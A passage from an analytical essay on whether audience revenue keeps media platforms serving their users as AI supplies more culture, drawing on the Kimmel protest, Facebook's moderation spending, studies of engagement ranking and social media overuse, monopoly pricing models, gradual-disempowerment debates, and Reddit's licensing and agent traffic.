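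This estimate of the protest is probably too high. Disney announced a price rise on 23 September, which gave people another reason to cancel before the end of the month. A household that dropped both services could appear in both totals, and some people probably resubscribed once Kimmel returned. Disney itself reported 196 million Disney+ and Hulu subscriptions at the end of the quarter, 12.4 million more than three months earlier, but much of that increase came from a deal with the cable company Charter.

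People other than subscribers also put pressure on Disney. More than 400 performers and other artists signed an open letter defending Kimmel's right to speak, and Hollywood unions condemned the suspension. Some people who worked with Disney said they would stop. Politicians pushed in both directions. Before the suspension, Brendan Carr, the head of the agency that licenses US television stations, had threatened action over Kimmel's remarks, but several politicians, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz, criticised Carr. Nexstar and Sinclair, which own many of the local stations that carry ABC, refused to show the programme and continued to refuse for several days after Disney brought it back.

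The cancellations could have persuaded Disney, or made it easier for the company to do what performers were already demanding. Disney decided within five days, so monthly estimates can't show which happened. Its managers would have seen daily figures that the public hasn't. The safest conclusion is that subscribers were imposing a real cost on Disney when it changed course.

The protest met all four conditions unusually well. Subscribers could cancel in a few minutes, and they knew what they were paying. Millions of them learned about the same grievance from the news on the same day. Once they had cancelled, Disney couldn't charge them again without their permission. People who only watched Kimmel on ABC, which is free to anyone with an aerial, had no such option. Viewers who wanted to punish the network for what it had done to a broadcast show had to stop paying for something else.

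Creators also did much of the organising. Famous performers told people what had happened and urged them to cancel, and the dispute was about a man viewers had watched for more than twenty years. An audience of the same size on an AI-supplied service would have the same power to cancel, but it might have nobody to defend and nobody well known to lead the protest. Losing creators could therefore make the audience less influential even if its leverage had grown.

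### Facebook's misinformation budget

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents. The New York Times reported that, according to one of them, Facebook allotted the United States 87% of its budget for time spent classifying misinformation and the rest of the world 13%. North America had only about 10% of Facebook's daily users.

Andy Stone, a spokesman for the company (since renamed Meta), replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out the outside fact-checkers Facebook paid, most of whom worked in other countries. The objection is reasonable, and the true division may have been less extreme, but Stone gave no figure to show by how much.

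Revenue per user was unequal too. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook earned $53.56 per monthly user in the United States and Canada, $16.87 in Europe, $4.05 in the Asia-Pacific region and $2.77 elsewhere. This fits the idea that a company looks after the people who bring in the most money.

Revenue can't be the only reason for the gap, though. If we treat North America's 10% of users as all American, the budget allowed about 60 times as much time per user in the United States as in the rest of the world, but revenue per user was only about nine times as high in the United States and Canada as elsewhere. The United States also held a presidential election in 2020, Facebook's managers lived there, and American politicians and journalists could cause them more trouble than those in most other countries. Software that recognised false claims was easier to build in English than in dozens of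 languages for which the company had little data.

According to other documents reported on by The Verge, Facebook had put India and Brazil in its highest category for election protection, alongside the United States, although each Indian or Brazilian user brought in little money. Their elections were large and attracted attention around the world.

The Wall Street Journal found that, outside the United States, Facebook's staff and contractors spent almost three times as long on "brand safety" as on misinformation. Brand safety includes keeping advertisements away from posts that might embarrass the advertiser. We would expect this if advertisers, who supply the money, have more influence than users. Unlike an Indian user who saw a false rumour, a company whose advertisement appeared beside it had a bill to dispute.

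In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook still earned about $68 from each user in the United States and Canada, compared with about $5.50 in the Asia-Pacific region. Meta stopped publishing these regional figures in 2024, which makes the comparison harder to repeat.

Meta's treatment of misinformation has changed in a way that revenue doesn't predict. In January 2025 the company announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users, while keeping fact-checkers in other countries for the time being. The users most valuable to advertisers were therefore the first to lose the service. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that the recent elections felt like a cultural turning point. Many Americans agreed with him and many didn't, so the decision wasn't simply neglect. But Americans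 hadn't become less valuable to advertisers, and the government in Washington was about to change.

In Europe, a law has given Facebook some of the incentive to protect users that revenue didn't. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to Facebook since 2023, requires very large platforms to assess the risks they pose to public debate and to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. That includes Maltese, even though Malta has only about half a million people and their attention can't be worth much to Meta.

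## What audience revenue leaves unprotected

Europe's rules on moderators don't govern which songs a streaming service recommends. A platform funded by its audience learns what people want mostly from what they buy, play and skip. This behaviour is a good guide to only some of their wants, and it provides no information about works they never had the chance to choose.

### Consumer demand as a check on culture

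The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the best case that demand will protect people. It accepts that AI may dominate the supply of culture, but argues that if people still have much more money than AI systems do, they will dominate demand, and works that people don't want will find few buyers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that an ideology hostile to human life could spread once it no longer needs human hosts. The post replies that people have strong instincts not to die and would have the money to favour something else.

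The post concedes that AI could exploit people's psychological weaknesses, and gives TikTok as a current example. It predicts that the problem will correct itself over time. People who consume harmful things will visibly do badly and lose status, while people who choose works that help them flourish will do well, and others will copy them. This resembles the older protection that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that the competition is between individuals rather than communities. The post doesn't present this argument as conclusive.

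Kulveit and colleagues could reply that AI could speed up cultural change. AI systems could make and test far more versions of a story or a slogan than human writers. Even if they only tried to please people, they could produce works that are both very appealing and deeply harmful. Societies have taken decades to grow wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive apps. Copying people who flourish is slow too, because it takes years to see who is flourishing, and by then the works may have changed.

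In the comments on the post, Jan Kulveit objects that the post treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. Whoever supplies most of the culture would then influence what buyers demand. As an example, he says that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money influence right-wing discussion in the United States and even Elon Musk's thinking. The post's author answers that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture, so humans will still control what forms their preferences. Another commenter, replying on Kulveit's behalf, notes that people already produce clickbait for profit, and that companies could own AI systems that do the same.

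I think the last reply is right that a listener gains no protection from the fact that the company manipulating her has human shareholders, but it doesn't show that the manipulation would succeed. Researchers can test part of this by comparing what people do on a platform with what the same people say they want. Most of their evidence comes from social media, where platforms have spent years choosing posts to hold people's attention.

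### What people react to and what they ask for

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter ranked posts by engagement, measured by behaviour such as clicks, replies and time spent. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see others like it.

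Overall, people liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. So the ranking held people's attention partly with political material they would rather not have seen, although it didn't serve them badly in general.

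Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When people consider what they want to see, they may choose calmer posts than they click on, but those posts aren't always more generous to the other side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to reorder, which may have left few civil posts from opponents to choose from.

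*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on X (formerly Twitter). The study recruited 715 American users in the autumn of 2024 and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring for others. The values in posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' own (average correlation 0.30), but the values that X's ranking favoured correlated negatively with them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a very small positive match for Republicans.

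Replies may explain it, because people mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values but also replied to posts they objected to. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Someone who writes "this is cruel" under a post may therefore get more posts like it. This explanation is tentative, because only 149 participants provided reactions that the researchers could analyse, and the study didn't test cause and effect.

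These results partly support the forum post. People chose whom to follow fairly well by their own standards, but problems arose when the platform inferred their wishes from quicker reactions. A music service may have less of this problem, since people rarely play songs in order to disagree with them.

Platforms can also ask people what they want, sometimes to their own benefit. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can help keep users. But survey answers are much rarer than clicks, and a company that sells advertising has less reason to use them if people then spend less time on its app.

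### How time spent can rise as value falls

Even a platform that wants to make its users happy can go wrong if it infers what they want from their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or ate them without thinking and now wishes the host would take the bowl away.

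Their model splits a user's choices between an impulsive part and a thoughtful part, and treats the thoughtful part's wishes as what the user really wants. Suppose a woman opens an app of short videos. While she still wants to watch, each video is worth v to her on average, and it takes up time that she could have spent on something else worth W. After each video, there is a chance q that she still wants another. There is also a chance p that the video makes her start the next one automatically, whether or not she wants it. Once she has had enough, further videos give her nothing and still cost her W each. On average, the number of videos she watches in a visit is

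1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the visit is worth this much to her:

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the videos she wanted, and the second part covers the rest. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, she wants five videos on average. The table shows what happens as the videos become harder to stop watching.

| Chance that a video pulls her into the next (p) | Videos watched per visit | Value of the visit to her |
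|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stops opening the app | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, she watches nearly twice as much but gets a fifth of the value. If the company judges the app by viewing time, it will think it is improving the app until she deletes it.

Viewing time would also rise if the videos got better. With p at 0 and q at 0.9, she would watch ten videos, want all of them and get a value of 10. The company can't tell from the length of her visits which kind of change it has made. Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat every tempting work as harmful, because a change that makes videos harder to stop watching can also make them more enjoyable.

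Her freedom to leave protects her only from visits worth less than nothing to her. The company can still reduce a visit's value from 5 to 1. A subscription would protect her a little more. If it cost her the equivalent of 1 per visit, she would cancel once the value fell below 1, and the company would earn nothing extra from the videos she didn't want. An advertising company, by contrast, would earn more from nine videos than from five.

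AI supply could make the problem worse by giving the company more control over p. Kleinberg and colleagues compared a platform choosing from a vast supply of content to a host who could engineer potato chips so that guests ate as many as possible. A company that generates its own videos can come closer to that. It could use the same control to make videos that are easy to stop watching, but its viewing figures would fall.

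### How much people overuse social media

The woman in the example at least knows what she will give up by visiting, but real users often misjudge this. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,933 American adults, run in 2020 and first published in 2022. Participants installed an app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and they consistently underestimated their future use.

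The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the other participants, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

Other participants got a tool for setting their own daily limits. Using it was optional and unpaid, but 89% did, and their social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. This is hard to explain if people's use of social media simply reflects what they want, because nobody with full self-control would pay for help using an app less.

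Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The amount was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The participants had answered Facebook advertisements and weren't typical of American adults, but weighting the sample to resemble the population made the estimate larger.

People can overuse social media and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the benefit from a single platform run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. Using less improved people's reported well-being only modestly. The harm may therefore be too small for a neighbour to notice. That is a problem for the forum post, because people can copy those who choose well only if they can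 see who is doing better.

The experiment also partly supports the post, because it found that people wanted to control their use. Other companies now sell apps that help them. But most phones and platforms put their own time limits deep in the settings, where few people use them. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. If other juries agree, the courts may give companies a reason to fix design problems that their customers' behaviour hasn't led them to fix.

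### Staying because everyone else does

The large estimates of benefit depend on how researchers ask the question. They usually ask how much one person would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else keeps using it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) also asked more than 1,000 American college students what it would be worth to them if their whole campus gave up the platform. They told students that some of the offers could be real, to encourage honest answers.

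| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user wants for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user wants for leaving when the researchers also ask other students to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount a user would pay for all participating students, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Same amount, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

The average student who used TikTok would want $55 to leave it on their own but would pay $24 for everyone to leave together. Fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for staying on a platform they wanted to be rid of. If TikTok charged a few dollars a month, many of these students would probably pay. The revenue would look like evidence that they valued the product, but they would be paying partly to avoid the discomfort of being the only one without it.

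The answers about particular platforms aren't entirely consistent. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on its presence on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Students may also care more about fitting in than older people do. Still, only 5% wanted a world without Maps, an app with no social side, so the students weren't objecting to technology in general.

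The problem also affects people who stay away. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would have paid something for others to stop using it. Someone who sensibly quits may look lonelier to her friends, who will then have little reason to copy her. As Bursztyn and colleagues point out, a company in this position can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product.

This trap may be weaker on an AI-supplied platform. If every listener gets different songs, nobody misses out on a song that all their friends are discussing. Allcott and colleagues also suggest that AI-generated content could make other people's presence on a platform a weaker reason to use it. This reasoning does not apply to self-control problems, because a person can watch too many videos alone.

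### Customers a company can take for granted

A platform could understand its audience perfectly and still neglect many of the people in it. The economist Michael Spence explained why in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). When a company with little competition decides how good to make its product, it considers how quality will affect the price it can charge. If it charges everyone the same price, that effect depends mostly on the customers who are close to leaving. Committed customers may care a lot about quality, but the price doesn't reflect how much, because they would have paid it anyway.

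Suppose a music service has 40 devoted listeners and 60 casual ones, and AI songs cost it nothing to supply. A devoted listener would pay up to 18 a month and a casual one up to 10. The service earns most by charging everyone 10, because at 18 it would keep only the devoted listeners and earn 720 instead of 1,000. It is considering two changes. A well-organised archive would be worth an extra 5 a month to each devoted listener and nothing to casual ones. Blander playlists would make the service worth 1 more to each casual listener and 2 less to each devoted one.

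| | Worth to a devoted listener | Worth to a casual listener | Worth to all 100 | Best single price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service as it is | 18 | 10 | 1,320 | 10 | 1,000 |
| With the archive | 23 | 10 | 1,520 | 10 | 1,000 |
| With blander playlists | 16 | 11 | 1,300 | 11 | 1,100 |

The archive would be worth 200 to listeners but add no revenue, so the company won't build it, however little it costs. Blander playlists would make the service worth less to its listeners as a whole, but they would bring in another 100 in revenue, and the devoted listeners would complain but stay.

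Even if AI-supplied content makes each subscriber more valuable to a company, the company has no stronger reason to please subscribers who will stay regardless. The increase in value may even lead it to change the service in ways that make it worse for them.

Companies can partly remedy this by charging different prices. If the service sold the archive separately for 5 a month, the devoted listeners would buy it and revenue would rise by 200. Separate pricing works for an archive but not for the general character of a service, such as which songs become well known. Competition also helps, because devoted listeners who have a good alternative can leave if the service ignores them.

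*A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms* (Weyl, 2010) extended Spence's point to platforms whose value depends on who else uses them. A profit-seeking platform considers how newcomers affect users who are close to leaving, but not how they affect everyone else. It might therefore undervalue a musician whom a small, loyal group adores. Tan and Wright (2018) showed that Weyl had misstated some key formulas. These formulas describe a platform's incentive to make small price changes, but not how far its prices are from the best ones overall. The correction limits what anyone can conclude about the size of the problem.

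### What creators did that no payment recorded

In the cases so far, the audience wanted something and the company misread or ignored it. Creators have also done things for the public that it couldn't or wouldn't have asked for.

One thing audience revenue leaves unprotected is a creator's refusal to make something. A company might tell a scriptwriter to end every episode of a children's programme on a cliffhanger, and she might refuse because she thinks children should find it easy to stop watching. If she wins, the company records less viewing. Parents might be grateful, but they never see the version she prevented, so they can't reward her for it. Such refusals leave few records, so it is hard to know how common they are.

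A scriptwriter's refusal works only if replacing her would hurt the company, so if AI can nearly match her work, she would lose her influence over the cliffhangers along with her pay. A company can also program its AI to refuse certain requests. That might be more reliable than hoping each writer has scruples, but the company sets the rule and can drop it without anyone else's agreement.

Creators also make things that nobody has asked for. Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* sold poorly after it came out in 1851 and became famous only in the 1920s, long after he died. A service that judged new works by their first week would have stopped recommending it. AI systems can also produce strange books, and far more of them, but they don't give a company a reason to keep offering a book that readers dislike at first.

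The market of Melville's day didn't reward him for *Moby-Dick* either, so AI wouldn't be taking away a payment he used to get. But he had already made his name with popular adventure stories, which helped him find a publisher for something odder. If AI supplies the adventure stories, a writer like him may never get that start.

A third service is arguing for people without power, which depends even less on what those people can pay. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, published his autobiography in 1845. Thousands of free readers bought it, but people still in slavery could hardly have done so. The market could spread his argument once he had written the book, but people in slavery had no way to commission one.

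A comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how such arguments can reach the powerful. In the age of kings, most people were commoners, so most of the best writers were commoners too, or at least not high aristocrats. Kings and nobles read them for pleasure, and some came to believe they should give up part of their power. The French court read Voltaire, although he opposed much of what it stood for, because no writer who flattered it was nearly as funny. The commenter thinks the threat of revolution did more to weaken kings, and Voltaire is an imperfect example of a democrat, since he was friendly with some monarchs. But his talent plausibly won him readers who didn't want to hear his opinions.

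The commenter draws a hopeful conclusion for the age of AI. Suppose groups on the side of humans pay for only 1% of AI-made works and groups on the side of AI pay for the other 99%. If a small budget is enough to make something about as entertaining as anything can be, both sides' works will be about equally entertaining, and people will choose the message they prefer, which will probably be the one that favours humans.

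This is reassuring when the audience's own interests are at stake, but less so when the audience is powerful and somebody else is suffering. With AI, the French court could have had a writer as witty as Voltaire who agreed with it about everything. People without power could have had an equally witty writer too, but the court would no longer have needed to read that writer to be amused. Abundant talent makes it easier for everyone to speak, but it also helps comfortable people avoid listening. Giving audiences more control over culture does not solve this, because the problem comes from the audience's own preferences.

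### Commissioning works and following the numbers

Audiences can now make up for some of these losses by commissioning works from AI tools. A Maltese family that no film company would serve can ask for a story in Maltese. Writing a request also takes more thought than letting the next video start, so commissioned works may be closer to what people want on reflection. Commissioning could serve small groups with unusual tastes much better than human creators ever did.

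But people can ask only for what they can imagine wanting, and few of Melville's readers would have requested long chapters on whales. People may also use requests to avoid disagreement, as Twitter users did when they asked for fewer attacks on their own side. A commissioned protest song may please the person who asked for it without reaching anyone who could change things. The company that runs the tool still decides which requests to accept.

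People can also exaggerate how much human creators protected audiences before AI arrived. Kulveit and colleagues note that many creators already catered to the quirks of recommendation algorithms, and Milli and colleagues warn that ranking by engagement may change what people post. A video maker who copies whatever held viewers' attention last week isn't protecting them from the platform, and replacing her with AI that does the same may leave them little worse off. Creators have also used their independence to flatter tyrants and spread hatred, so a creator's freedom to ignore the audience doesn't always benefit the public.

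This reply is convincing for the typical creator but less so for the unusual one. If 95 writers in 100 write what audience figures favour, the public may still depend on the other five for the books that change its mind. Some of those five will carry on without a platform's money, since a songwriter with a day job can write protest songs in the evening. A reporter without a salary would find it harder to spend a year investigating how a factory treats its workers, who may be too frightened to talk until they have met the reporter several times.

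## How a platform could stop needing audiences

Even a platform that misreads its audience has a reason to keep it as long as the audience supplies the revenue. Four developments could weaken that reason. People could run out of money, someone else could pay the platform more than they do, or AI agents could read and watch in their place. Software could also predict people's reactions so well that the platform no longer had to observe them, although it would still need them to pay.

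### Audiences with little to spend

Subscriptions depend directly on household income. Advertising depends on it too, because a shoe company pays to reach people who can afford shoes. If incomes fell far enough, a platform couldn't save itself by switching from one to the other.

Most people get their spending money from work, so Kulveit and colleagues expect households to have less to spend as AI does more of that work, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. In their simplified model of one possible future, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. If that happened, a platform's revenue could look healthy until shortly before it fell.

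The paper describes a milder and a harsher outcome. In the milder one, people stay well off through investments or government payments, while AI activity makes up more and more of the economy. A listener whose income held steady could keep her subscription, however much companies spent on data centres. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues note that entertainment could still be abundant, because machine thinking would be cheap. But a film platform would earn hardly anything from people who struggled to buy food.

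*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people will lose their wages but doubts that AI systems will end up with the money. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, such as shares and computers. If machines do earn wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, because companies can quickly build more. Governments could also tax any wages above that cost at more than 50% and give the revenue to people. The post adds that the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper's argument about culture depends on its argument about the economy, since the paper gives little separate reason to think that people will stop being the main consumers of culture.

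This is a good reply for people as a whole. But the post concedes that only a small fraction of people would own the capital, and a platform's revenue depends on how many people can pay as well as on their total income.

Suppose 100 people each earn 50,000 a year and spend 120 of it on a music service. The service takes in 12,000. Then AI replaces their work, and five of them, who own the machines, receive 900,000 each. The other 95 get a little over 5,000 each and cancel their subscriptions. Total income is still 5 million, but the service now earns only 600 at the old price.

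The platform could recover the whole 12,000 by charging each of the five owners 2,400, about the same share of an owner's income as 120 was before. For that price, the owners would probably want something made for them. The composer Joseph Haydn worked under such an arrangement. His employer, Prince Nikolaus Esterházy, played the baryton, a rare stringed instrument, so Haydn wrote more than 120 trios for it. A platform with five rich patrons would still depend on a human audience, but that audience would no longer include most of the public.

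Taxes could bring the public back as customers. If the government took half of the owners' income and divided it equally among all 100 people, each would receive 22,500, and many could afford the service again. The company that runs the service would benefit, but it has little reason to campaign for the tax, because its customers would spend most of the money elsewhere.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, challenges gradual accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' on whether people would win such a tax. Jedlička argues that these accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. People who lose their jobs can organise, vote, strike or revolt, and many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals who may be better at organising than the workers earlier machines replaced. The European Union, with its tradition of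 workers' rights and social security, may also absorb job losses better than the United States. A streaming service could therefore lose its paying public in one country and keep it in another.

The critique shows that losing a wage needn't mean losing the power to buy, but it doesn't show that people would win the fight. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, but their direct effect was short-lived. Jedlička also accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Timing may matter too. If wages rise before they collapse, people will have the least reason to protest while their strikes could still hurt employers. After the collapse, they would still have their votes, at least in a democracy.

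Platforms' accounts show no sign of this route yet. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the discussion site Reddit earned $847 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, 54% more than a year earlier. Reddit attributed the growth to higher prices as well as more ads. Advertisers would be unlikely to pay more to reach people who couldn't buy anything. But total advertising revenue could hold up while many households grew poorer, because the rich do so much of the spending. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of American earners accounted for nearly half of consumer spending.

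### Other people's money

A platform could also stop depending on its audience, even one that still has plenty to spend, if its income from other sources grew large enough. AI developers are the most obvious new source, because they pay for text, music and video to train their models or to answer users' questions.

Reddit is a useful test because its users have written so much that developers want. Fortune (2024) reported that Reddit had signed licensing deals in January of that year worth a total of $203 million over several years. Its licensing customers include Google and OpenAI. According to PPC Land, Reddit reports this income under "other revenue", which also includes premium subscriptions, so the figures below overstate its licensing income.

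| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $549 million | $847 million |
| Other revenue, including licensing | $36 million | $48 million |
| Other revenue as a share of the total | 6.2% | 5.4% |

Reddit's other revenue grew by about a third, but its advertising revenue grew faster, so the share of its income that depended on its audience rose slightly. A 6% fall in advertising revenue would cost Reddit more than losing all its other revenue. The New York Times is in a similar position. Amazon reportedly pays the newspaper $20–25 million a year to use its journalism in AI products, about 1% of the newspaper's revenue.

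Licensing also works better for a platform that keeps its creators than for one that has replaced them. Developers pay Reddit for human conversation. They have much less reason to buy machine-made songs, which they could generate themselves. An AI-supplied music service could sell records of which songs people preferred, but it would need an audience to produce those records.

Charging AI crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for AI companies, is a newer idea. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) gives the example of Pay Per Crawl, a system from the internet company Cloudflare that lets a website set a price for each page. When a crawler requests a page, it gets a refusal that states the price, and it can then repeat the request with an agreement to pay. At a hypothetical one cent a page, Reddit would have to sell about 85 billion page requests a quarter, or more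 than 900 million a day, to match its advertising income.

AI companies have so far done more to threaten Reddit's main income than to replace it. Google now answers many questions on its own search page, partly from Reddit discussions, so fewer people click through to Reddit. In October Reddit warned that its daily users, then about 130 million, could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. Its shares fell 29% the next day, according to ykevinzhang. Investors evidently didn't expect payments from AI companies to make up for the lost users, although they were also reacting to a forecast of slower growth.

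The loss may be smaller than the number of visitors suggests. Rijo notes that people who log in and use the app bring in more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience, while those who arrive from a search are worth less. Reddit is now concentrating on the first group. It planned to begin testing a version that only logged-in people can read, which would help it target advertisements and keep out AI crawlers (Vargas, *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, 2026). It is also closing two free ways for software to collect its posts, one in November 2026 and the other in March 2027 (MediaPost, *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements*, 2026). This may push more developers to pay, but so far Reddit has mainly tried to keep users it can identify.

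Licensing could stall if developers decide they have enough human writing, learn to do without it, or win the right to use public pages for free. Reddit would also soon have nothing new to license if its readers left, because they are largely the same people as its writers.

A parent company with other businesses can fund a platform more generously. The Information reported in March 2025 that Apple was losing more than $1 billion a year on its video streaming service, a sum Apple could easily afford. X has moved further from relying on its audience. Its advertising income fell by about half after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Musk's AI company, xAI, took it over in 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. X's posts help train xAI's models, so the group has a reason to keep the site running even if advertising doesn't cover its costs.

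A parent company usually still wants an audience for some purpose. Apple may hope that its programmes make people more attached to its devices, and an owner who wants political influence needs people to influence. But such an owner doesn't need them to pay, so listeners who cancelled their subscriptions in protest would do little damage unless enough of them also stopped listening. The subsidy can end abruptly, as it did when OpenAI closed Sora.

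### Share and margin

If other income did grow very large, the audience would supply a small share of the total, but the platform could still have reason to care about it. Suppose a company earns 95 from its audience and 5 from licensing, and licensing then grows to 285 while the audience pays the same amount. The audience's share of income falls from 95% to 25%, but the company would still lose 95 if the audience left.

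| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Audience revenue | 95 | 95 |
| Licensing income | 5 | 285 |
| Audience's share of the total | 95% | 25% |
| Revenue lost if the whole audience leaves | 95 | 95 |
| Revenue lost if all the licensees leave | 5 | 285 |

The audience's share has fallen by almost three-quarters, but its leverage hasn't changed. If a better search tool costs 4 and keeps listeners who pay 10, a company that wants profit will build it whether the audience's share is large or small. Profit from another source gives the company no reason to give up the 6 it would make from those listeners.

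Growth in licensing revenue changes the platform's behaviour when its payers want incompatible things. Suppose the licensees, who are AI developers, want to show the platform's works in full inside their own products. This would cost the platform 20 in audience revenue, because some people would stop visiting. Before licensing grew, the developers could threaten to withdraw only 5, so the platform would refuse. Afterwards they could threaten to withdraw 285, so it would probably agree, even though the audience had not changed.

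Reddit's dispute with Google is a real case of the reverse, in which advertising brings in far more than the deal does. In July 2026, Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* reported that Reddit might give up the deal to stop Google from turning its discussions into answers that people read without leaving Google. Reddit earned about $2.9 billion from advertising in the four quarters to September, so the deal was worth about 2% of that. If the deal costs Reddit more than 2% of its advertising revenue, Reddit is better off without it, provided that ending it stops the answers and doesn't also drive away the visitors Google still sends.

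Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, publicly took the audience's side. "People don't want a summary of Reddit; they want Reddit," he wrote to investors, as quoted in eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*. Little money depended on his taking the other side. If Google were paying Reddit $6 billion a year, Reddit's managers might be more willing to believe that people want summaries.

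A shortage of computing power can also lead a company to neglect a profitable audience. Suppose serving the audience takes 50 units of computing and brings in 95, or 1.9 per unit, while business customers would pay 4 per unit. If the company can't get more computing, it earns 105 more by giving all 50 units to the businesses. If it can rent extra computing for 1.5 per unit, it should serve both. Such a shortage threatens generated video more than music, because sending an existing song to another listener takes very little computing.

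The audience's share of revenue matters more when the owner cares about something besides profit. Offending an audience that supplies 95% of revenue could bankrupt the company, but if it supplies only 25%, the owner can indulge a political cause or a personal taste, lose the whole audience and still have a business. External rent gives a similar freedom to a ruler, who may also want things other than the most revenue possible.

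### Agents as an audience

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision, can already read articles, compare products and place orders. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for AI access, counted one visit by an AI bot for every 31 human visits to its customers' sites in the last quarter of 2025, up from one for every 200 at the start of that year. TollBit profits from concern about bots, and its count includes programs that only copy pages. The figures show that machines are doing more of the reading, but not whether they are choosing what anyone reads or buys.

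Agents are a problem for platforms that sell attention. ykevinzhang observes that when an agent browses for someone, no human sees the advertisement. Some publishers have responded by running advertisements that only agents can see.

Whether such advertising works depends on how agents choose. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents based on several AI models in a mock online shop, varying the order, prices, ratings and labels of the products. The agents tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and favour those the shop endorsed. A product's position on the page also mattered a great deal, though different models preferred different positions. Sellers can influence agents through a product's description, since small changes written by another AI system to appeal to the agents sometimes won the product many more sales.

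Agents could even give audiences more power. People forget to cancel subscriptions, and they watch the next video because it starts by itself. An agent that worked faithfully for its user could compare every music service each month, switch to the best one, and cancel the old subscription even if the cancel button was hidden. Platforms have reason to resist this. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected that the agent didn't identify itself, and Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements. If a platform admits only its own agent, that agent may put the platform's interests ahead of the user's.

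To find out whether agents have replaced a human audience, we can follow the money back to its source.

| What the agent does | Who pays for it | Where that money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises articles for a reader | An AI company, if it buys a licence or pays for each page | The company's users, its advertisers or its investors |
| Chooses a gift and orders it | A shop that wants the agent's attention | The person who buys the gift |
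| Studies a market for a manufacturer | The manufacturer | The people or firms that buy its products |
| Plays songs to collect fraudulent royalties | A streaming service | Human subscribers |

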